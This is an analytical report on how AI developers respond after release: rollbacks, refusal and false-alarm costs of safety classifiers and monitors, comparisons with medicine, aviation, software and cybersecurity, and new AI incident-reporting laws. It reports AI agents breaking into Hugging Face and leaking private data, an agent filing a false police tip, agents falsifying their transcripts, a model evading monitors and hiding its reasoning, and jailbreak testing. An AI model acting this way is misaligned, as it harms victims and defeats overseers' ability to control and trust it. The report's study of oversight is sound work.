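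Rolling back or shutting down a model cannot make leaked data secret again. During the break-in, agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and one agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and access keys to make them useless, but nobody can do the same with source code or a person's medical history.

Similarly, a rollback does not undo actions a model has already completed. Withdrawing Claude Haiku 4.5 would not have removed its false tip from the police's inbox. The police needed to be told quickly that the tip was false, and Services Australia needed to know about the flaw in its server. In such cases quick notification does more good than a rollback, so the 29-day delay in the Medicare case was a failure of containment as well as candour.

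Sometimes a company has no obviously safe earlier version to restore. Anthropic's incidents involved several models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced safeguards when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it was already on sale with the full set. The companies therefore mostly restricted what their models could reach, by cutting off internet access and strengthening the sandboxes. This is often the better measure for agents, because it prevents the next harmful action whichever model attempts it. For an irreversible action, such as sending a message to the police, a company can require a person's approval before the agent acts.

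## What false alarms cost

Asking a person to approve an agent's action is worthwhile if the agent was about to do damage. Otherwise it is a nuisance, and in the cost rule that nuisance is part of C, the cost of tightening early. False alarms come in three forms that differ in who bears the burden and how easy the mistake is to spot, so companies know some parts of C quite well and others hardly at all.

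| False alarm | Who pays | Can anyone see the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless model held back | The developer loses sales, and would-be users lose whatever the model would have done for them | Hardly ever |
| A harmless request refused | The person who made it | Often, if somebody reads the request, though the person's intentions may stay unclear |
| Harmless agent activity stopped | The user or researcher whose task fails, and the staff who investigate | Usually, by comparing the agent's actions with its instructions |

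A company hears from customers whose requests it wrongly refused, but seldom from anyone its filters protected, so complaints are a poor guide to whether a filter is worth having.

### Refused requests

The best public figures on false alarms are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the kind of filter it switched on with Claude Opus 4. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it.

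The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested a version aimed only at chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but that is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95 per cent of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, against 14 per cent without them.

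Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had a much larger sample. They ran a new system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic throughout December 2025, as a trial separate from the live filters, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. They also compared it with three other designs:

| Design | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
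|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Newest design | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The paper's headline comparison, from 0.38 per cent to 0.05, probably overstates the improvement in refusals. The 0.38 figure comes from a 2025 test that covered a different subject with different thresholds, and in the paper's table the older design refuses only 0.073 per cent. The newest design refuses slightly more often than two of the others. Its lead in resisting attacks is also uncertain, because it rests on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 28 per million.

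The fall in computation is much clearer. The newest design starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe takes almost no computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older design's computation, not of the model's. If the older design added about 23.7 per cent to the model's computation, as the 2025 version did, the newest adds less than 1 per cent.

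On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 50,000 refusals a day, and 0.38 per cent means 380,000. Cunningham and colleagues did not work out how many of these refusals were correct, so the rates are upper limits on wrongful refusals. But real attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. If there were 100 a day and the classifier caught all of them, 499 of every 500 refusals would be mistakes even at the lower rate.

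An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals among chemistry questions. If 1 per cent of all requests concerned sensitive chemistry or biology, and every refusal fell among them, one in 20 of those requests would be refused. A toxicologist might reasonably give up on the product even though its overall refusal rate was very low.

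### Interrupted work

Monitoring uses computing even when it raises no alarms. It adds an estimated 20 per cent, roughly, to the computing OpenAI uses for monitored models, and the amount varies widely between kinds of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the extra computing as a fifth of an advanced cluster, which overstates it because the 20 per cent applies only to monitored models. If those models used half of a cluster's computing, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total.

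OpenAI is paying for the monitoring, at least at first, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit before 2030, so investors are in effect paying for part of it. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

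A false alarm from the monitor can interrupt a user's legitimate work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intended. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops, and there is no general way to resume the conversation, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*. The guide also warns that a flag does not establish that the user or the agent did anything wrong.

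Neither OpenAI's warning nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's launch, gives a rate of wrongful interruptions. The nearest figure comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests fewer interruptions, but a false-alarm rate can't be calculated without the number of flags and the share that were correct, and neither is available.

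Fewer flags could also mean more missed problems. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses problems in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. A company in that position can reduce the number of flags without knowing how much safety it has given up.

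Restrictions can also burden harmless people even when the alarm about the model is correct. Astra had Critical cyber ability, but most people who want help with security work are not criminals. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI conceded that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

### The 30-minute rule

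The system that monitors OpenAI's own research aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the monitor first detected it, which is too long if the agent needs only minutes to copy a database.

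The rule matters most for ambiguous alerts. Before the rule, staff who were unsure could let the work continue, as they did with the agents' messages on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Now anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe.

Suppose that 100 severe alerts include 5 real dangers, and that staff can clear 60 of the false ones in half an hour. The other 40 remain uncertain. Staff miss all 5 dangers if they let the uncertain work continue, whereas pausing it catches all 5 but also interrupts 35 harmless activities. Pausing is better if a missed danger does more than seven times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A breach of another company's systems seems easily that much worse, since developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last one.

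Staff under pressure may call an alert false just to keep a run going. Requiring that an alert be "conclusively" false helps only if somebody later checks their decisions. But a pause gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm was false, so OpenAI can learn the monitor's error rate and improve it. A company that holds back a whole model usually learns much less.

### Models held back

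OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Nobody can find out whether this was a false alarm, just as nobody could for the releases that Abaluck's forecasters would block. Even a release followed by a year without incident would prove little, because a rare disaster might not have happened yet. OpenAI released a corrected version in November, but that doesn't settle the question because it is a different model.

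The people who lose most from a mistaken delay don't know it. A patient whose doctor would have made a better diagnosis with the new model won't know to complain, so the developer can only guess how many such people there are. Comparing the withheld model with a similar one already on sale gives some evidence, but the two are rarely similar enough, as in the dispute over Claude Mythos.

GPT-2 is a rare case in which a developer held a model back and later published all of it. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

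By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its partners' research gave the original fear some support. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But the version public since August had scored 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little danger.

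Opinions of the episode still differ. At the time, the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible research. OpenAI's review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), defended the staged release because it gave people time to study the risks between stages. Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's restriction could have protected people for only about six months.

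The GPT-2 warning looks like a false alarm as a prediction of immediate harm, although machine-written text is hard to trace and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The decision to release the model in stages was more defensible, because publishing weights is irreversible, the delay was short, and each stage produced information about the next. The delay did set researchers back, mostly by making them wait nine months.

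### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

If false alarms teach people to disregard warnings, each one does more harm than interrupting work. Tornado warnings are the best-studied example. Schneier (2012) recounts in *The Problem of False Alarms* that after a tornado destroyed much of Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, one critic argued that too many sirens had trained residents "to NOT act when the sirens sounded". Some of those sirens had sounded for tornadoes that forecasters had detected incorrectly, and others had sounded across a whole county when only a small part of it was in danger.

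In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. A local ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The study measured actual casualties rather than what people say they would do.

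Later surveys make the explanation less certain. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. But the actual ratio did not predict residents' estimates of it, as one would expect if they had learned from experience to distrust the sirens. Something else about those counties may account for part of the difference. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action.

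An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Giving volunteers the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

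US forecasters later raised their threshold for a tornado warning without becoming more skilful, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They issued fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms, but he and Sutter estimated in a 2009 study that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not expect to save lives just by trading one for the other.

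Security teams are a closer comparison for AI monitoring, because analysts deal with alarms all day. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that analysts complained about had correctly flagged an unusual event, such as an administrator working at night, that had an innocent explanation. More information about the organisation would remove such alarms without making the detector less sensitive.

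In a 2023 experiment, Layman and Roden asked two groups of people to classify simulated security alarms, of which 50 per cent were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer, and its precision (the share of the alarms it judged real that were in fact real) was 47 per cent lower. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

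The lower precision may reflect the larger share of false alarms rather than tiredness or carelessness. If analysts recognise 80 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false alarms, their precision is 80 per cent when half the alarms are false, but 39 per cent when 86 per cent are false. That drop is about as large as the one in the experiment. The extra time is more convincing evidence that false alarms do harm, and it matters under a rule that allows only 30 minutes. But a short experiment can't show what months of false alarms would do.

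Together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably make people respond less well, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is little reason to expect a few more to make people stop paying attention. Fatigue doesn't explain OpenAI's failure on 27 June, because staff did investigate that alert. The frost experiment suggests that adding a well-calibrated probability to alerts would be an easy improvement. OpenAI's alerts to outside developers give at most a category of concern, and a probability might help people decide how urgently to respond.

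### Making false alarms cheaper

Whether a filter's mistakes are worth tolerating depends on what a miss would cost. Imagine that each wrongful refusal costs a user $1 in time and annoyance, and that the filter exists to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 billion. On 100 million requests a day, with every refusal counted as a mistake, the filter pays for itself if it reduces the annual probability of the disaster by at least this much:

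| Refusal rate | Annual cost of refusals | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $18 million | 0.18 percentage points |
| 0.38% | $139 million | 1.4 percentage points |
| 44% | $16 billion | More than 100 points, so never |

The danger is the same in every row. Anthropic's engineers changed the answer by making the filter more accurate, without learning anything new about weapons.

Missing a real problem can also lead to heavier restrictions later. OpenAI would have lost some research time by stopping one test on 27 June, but far less than it lost in the shutdowns that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

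A company can also make each false alarm less burdensome without having fewer of them. Anthropic's probe flags about 110 queries for every one the system refuses, but most of those flags only trigger a second check, which the user never notices. OpenAI's internal monitoring is built similarly. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes to a full investigation, before the human response.

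The burden of false alarms depends just as much on what happens after the last check. If a monitor wrongly flags 1,000 tasks a day and each user spends a minute approving the action, users lose about 17 hours a day in total. If each user has to repeat two hours of work instead, they lose 2,000 hours. OpenAI could therefore make its monitor far less burdensome for outside developers by letting them resume a stopped task after review, even if it flagged as many tasks as before. However, user review doesn't protect against malicious users, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

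OpenAI's monitor for outside users runs in parallel with the agent to avoid slowing down harmless work, so an action may be complete before the monitor stops the task. That is acceptable when the user can restore a deleted file from a backup. For a payment or the publication of private data, the check has to come first, which delays every such action, including the great majority that are harmless.

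## What other industries and new AI laws show about incident response

Most older industries combine checks before release with responses to harm. Medicine regulators, aviation authorities, software companies and security teams all do both. Their records give some idea of how many problems careful checks miss and how long people take to act on them.

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it on people, usually in three phases. In the early phases, researchers look for obvious harm and a workable dose in small groups. In the last, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in a few hundred to 3,000 patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and the FDA can add a warning,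 restrict the drug's use or seek its withdrawal.

Even a large drug trial can miss a rare side effect. By the 3/n bound, if none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would mean up to 1,000 cases among a million people taking the drug.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often the FDA acted on safety problems after approval. The study followed 222 new drugs and biological medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

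Nearly a third of approved drugs had a problem serious enough for official action, but the FDA could usually deal with it by changing the warnings. This gives some support for keeping a range of measures ready after an AI release, because a rollback will often be more than the problem needs. But the study counted regulators' actions, so a drug that the FDA watched closely could look worse than one it neglected. The 4.2 years also includes the time the FDA took to decide, so it is longer than the detection delay.

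AI developers could hardly work this slowly. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, so a fault that took four years to find would probably be in a model that few people still used. Developers' servers can record what a model did, which is a large advantage over drug regulators, who often depend on a doctor connecting a symptom with a pill. But a model, unlike a drug, can detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

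### Aircraft

An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. After certification, regulators can order repairs or new procedures, and as a last resort they can ground every aircraft of that type.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, but the safety assessment did not reflect the change. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people.

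The FAA responded nine days later with an emergency directive on how pilots should handle the fault. In December, its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its several decades of service. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

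China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March and the US on 13 March. The Chinese authorities acted because the two crashes looked alike, while the FAA waited for flight-tracking data and physical evidence that linked them. No MAX crashed in those two days, so the FAA's wait did no visible harm. The harmful delay came between the two crashes, when every regulator kept the plane in service. US airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

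The December estimate is a reason for caution about using forecasts as triggers, because it made a delay of a few months look tolerable to the FAA. It projected 15 crashes over 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years, for an eventual fleet of thousands. Fewer than 400 of the planes were flying by March 2019, so on that estimate a second crash within five months of the first should have been very unlikely. One crash can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it was probably much too low.

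An airliner crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. But in the AI cases, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and Services Australia did not know there had been a break-in. Regulators can also keep an aircraft on the ground, but withdrawing published model weights does not remove the copies people have already made. The closest AI equivalent to a grounding is the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It was prompted by a jailbreak report, which is far weaker evidence than two crashes, and the resulting suspension lasted less than three weeks.

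### Software updates

A software company can test an update on its own machines and then release it in stages, perhaps to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. Automatic monitors compare errors in the new and old versions, and restore the old version if the new one does worse. Each stage tests the update before the next, so a staged rollout is partly anticipatory and partly reactive.

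On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software without releasing it in stages. A bug in the company's own checking program had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had hit about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, and it took until 29 July to get about 99 per cent of the affected software back online.

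CrowdStrike contained the fault in 78 minutes, much faster than any AI company managed in the incidents described earlier, but this prevented little of the harm because computers crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1 per cent of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but it exempted these data files because they helped the program recognise new attacks and customers needed that protection quickly. The outage therefore came from a reactive safety measure. An AI company that rushes out a new filter or system prompt after an incident takes a similar risk, so OpenAI had good reason to take about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o.

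Staging works less well for faults that are harder to see than a crash. OpenAI had tested the flattering GPT-4o on a small group of users, and they liked it. Even with the right measure, each stage has to last long enough to reveal the fault. In the earlier example of an update that raises harmful events from 1 to 3 per 100,000 turns, a perfect monitor needs about 1.6 million turns to detect the change. A service with 100 million turns a day reaches that number in 23 minutes if all traffic goes to the new version, but in about a day and a half if only 1 per cent does.

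About 50 harmful events occur before the alarm with either a full release or a 1 per cent release. Staging reduces the harm that occurs afterwards, while staff respond. If they need another day to restore the old version, a full release will produce about 3,000 more harmful events and the 1 per cent release about 30. Staging is therefore most useful where a company can detect a fault much faster than it can fix it.

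### Cybersecurity

Security teams assume that some attacks will succeed. Before connecting a system to a network they scan it for known flaws, test who can get access, and sometimes hire people to attack it. For what happens next, many follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. The current edition, published in April 2025, spreads the work over six functions:

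- *Govern, Identify and Protect* cover the preparation. An organisation decides who is responsible, lists its systems and their weaknesses, and puts defences and backups in place.
- *Detect, Respond and Recover* cover the incident. Staff find and analyse the attack, contain it, tell the people affected, and restore normal service.

Lessons from any of these, including lessons from exercises, feed back into all the others. In a typical exercise, staff talk through an invented attack and may discover that the only person allowed to shut down a server is on holiday, or that nobody has a phone number for the company whose data has leaked.

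Such a plan is written in anticipation, although it takes effect only after an incident. The people writing it need some idea of what could go wrong, but not of when it will happen or how likely it is. In the cost rule, rehearsal mainly lowers d. With a loss of 100 and a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, a plan that cuts d from 0.3 to 0.2 saves 0.5 on average. It would be worth having if it cost half as much as the early safeguards in the original example, and unlike those safeguards, it doesn't cause requests to be refused.

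IBM's 2022 survey of data breaches gives a rough measure of the benefit of preparing. Breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organisations that had a response team and regularly tested their plan, and $5.92 million at organisations that did neither. Organisations that rehearse are probably better at security in other ways too, which would explain part of the difference.

A security team can usually disconnect an infected computer and restore a clean backup, but an AI company may not have one if the fault lies in what a model has learned. OpenAI's October cases also suggest that agents may weaken the monitoring that responders rely on. Ordinary incident response plans assume that the victim will lead the response. When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's systems, the developer and the victim have to work together, because the developer may hold most of the evidence while the victim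 controls the systems that need repair.

### What the new AI rules require

California, New York and the EU have written rules that set duties before a model's release and require incident reports afterwards. None of these rules requires a regulator to approve a model before release, the way the FDA approves drugs.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
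| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A voluntary way to meet duties already in force under the EU's AI Act |
| Before release | Publish a transparency report, including the results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Much the same | Complete a full risk assessment and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
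| Most urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | 24 hours, on a similar test | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out developers' duties and deadlines in California, and the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out those in New York. In New York, a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object before the release. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

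The EU code requires more before release. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training. It must also estimate, and justify, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This estimate is similar to the dated forecasts in METR's template policy. Companies benefit from signing because regulators will presume that those who follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

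Reporting deadlines also start at different points. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has. In the EU, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Early reports are bound to be incomplete, and New York lets developers amend their reports later.

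### Which incidents count

A short reporting deadline makes no difference if the law does not cover the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks SB 53's narrower approach was a mistake.

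New York's shorter deadline might not have helped. Its law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

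Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so the last kind of incident might apply, but this is unclear. The Medicare breach seems even further from meeting the definition. If the law had covered it, a 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented the case, would have fallen on 15 August, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so either deadline would have been an improvement.

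The EU code has a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve a model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face seems to qualify, though that depends largely on what counts as serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear.

This is an odd gap for laws whose main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies disclose how they manage risk, the state checks, and later policy can draw on the results. The law is a good example of the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. But a state that hears only about deaths and disasters will learn little from near misses, which are more common and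 do less harm.

A definition that covered everything would be no better. Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts picked out 9.2 million, and Claude found four serious incidents among them. Aviation uses separate channels. Operators must report accidents, while pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. AI regulators could likewise require prompt reports of serious cases and periodic summaries of the rest.

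Outsiders cannot yet judge how well California's system works. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the individual reports are exempt from its public-records law. Penalties are modest. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

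### Testing agreements and proposals for stronger powers

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after release. It made further agreements of this kind in 2026. Government testers may have expertise that companies lack, especially on weapons, and they have less reason to want a model released. But the 2024 agreements gave them no power to block a release, so the developer still decided what to do about a bad result.

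The federal government has also resisted state rules. A presidential order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

California has nevertheless begun to consider going further. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations the state published two months later. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an immediate shutdown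 in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These proposals are largely a response to incidents. The announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws elsewhere. About four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the recommendations, which are not yet law. A legislature can usefully create powers such as the shutdown power in advance, so that officials can use them within hours, because creating them after an emergency begins would be too late. Each company would also need a tested way to shut a model down. When OpenAI stopped the models behind the break-in, it at first overlooked a version that was still running.

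### What happens after prevention fails

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that companies and governments have neglected this kind of preparation. Mengesha writes that company policies concentrate on tests and release decisions, and that nobody has settled how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together after a serious failure. Each would pay for its own preparations but share the benefit with everyone else, so they all do too little.

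Mengesha looks to fields that agreed on procedures before an incident. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue over terms during one. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the US, a designated agency for each critical sector brings companies together to share warnings.

Mengesha proposes a registry for AI, run by a public authority. Experts would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems, and each organisation would file a plan saying what it would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

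Mengesha supports the argument with comparisons but did not systematically code the companies' policies, so the paper cannot show how many lack a given provision. Mengesha also describes the policies as firmly committing companies to withhold models that lack the required safeguards, which overstates the commitment in Anthropic's current policy. And a company could file an impressive plan that it had no ability or intention to carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges.

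The incidents of 2026 nevertheless fit the diagnosis well. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to a public tip-off address, and it first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. A shared list of security contacts and a rule for notifying victims would have dealt with much of this at very little cost. The full registry is harder to assess because nobody has tried it for AI.

### How company frameworks score

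*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

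The study's closest thing to an overall score for learning from deployment is its risk treatment category, which covers safeguards and continuous monitoring. The median score was 21 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a major purpose of monitoring after release. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks did not commit anyone independent to checking that staff had acted on what they learned.

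Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies' documents promise, not what the companies do, so a company with excellent monitoring and a vague policy would score poorly. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal that three of them helped write. Several frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's, so the ranking is out of date.

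Stelling and colleagues also question how far AI can follow older industries, which improved largely by learning from accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible, capabilities may advance before anyone has applied the lessons of the last accident, and a model might hide what it can do. Competition adds pressure to move quickly. This is a strong argument against waiting for a first catastrophe, but a weaker one for ordinary failures, since OpenAI changed its release process after the flattering GPT-4o update and extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

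### What incident databases can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of oversight in actual failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that bore on oversight after release, excluding malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and other cases that did not fit. A program then searched the reports for words suggesting that an organisation had met nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for AI risks.

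In 77.1 per cent of the 480 incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. It found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent, but signs of continuous monitoring under NIST's framework in only 9.4 per cent. Organisations found 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the other 456.

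Mumtaz and colleagues rely most on a comparison between these two groups. They classed 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3 per cent of the others. They warn that the 24 internally detected incidents may come from unusually well-run organisations. A more basic problem is that the program used how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance. An organisation that found its own fault was therefore likely to be classed as monitoring its system, so much of the gap comes from the coding and is weak evidence on whether monitoring improves the response.

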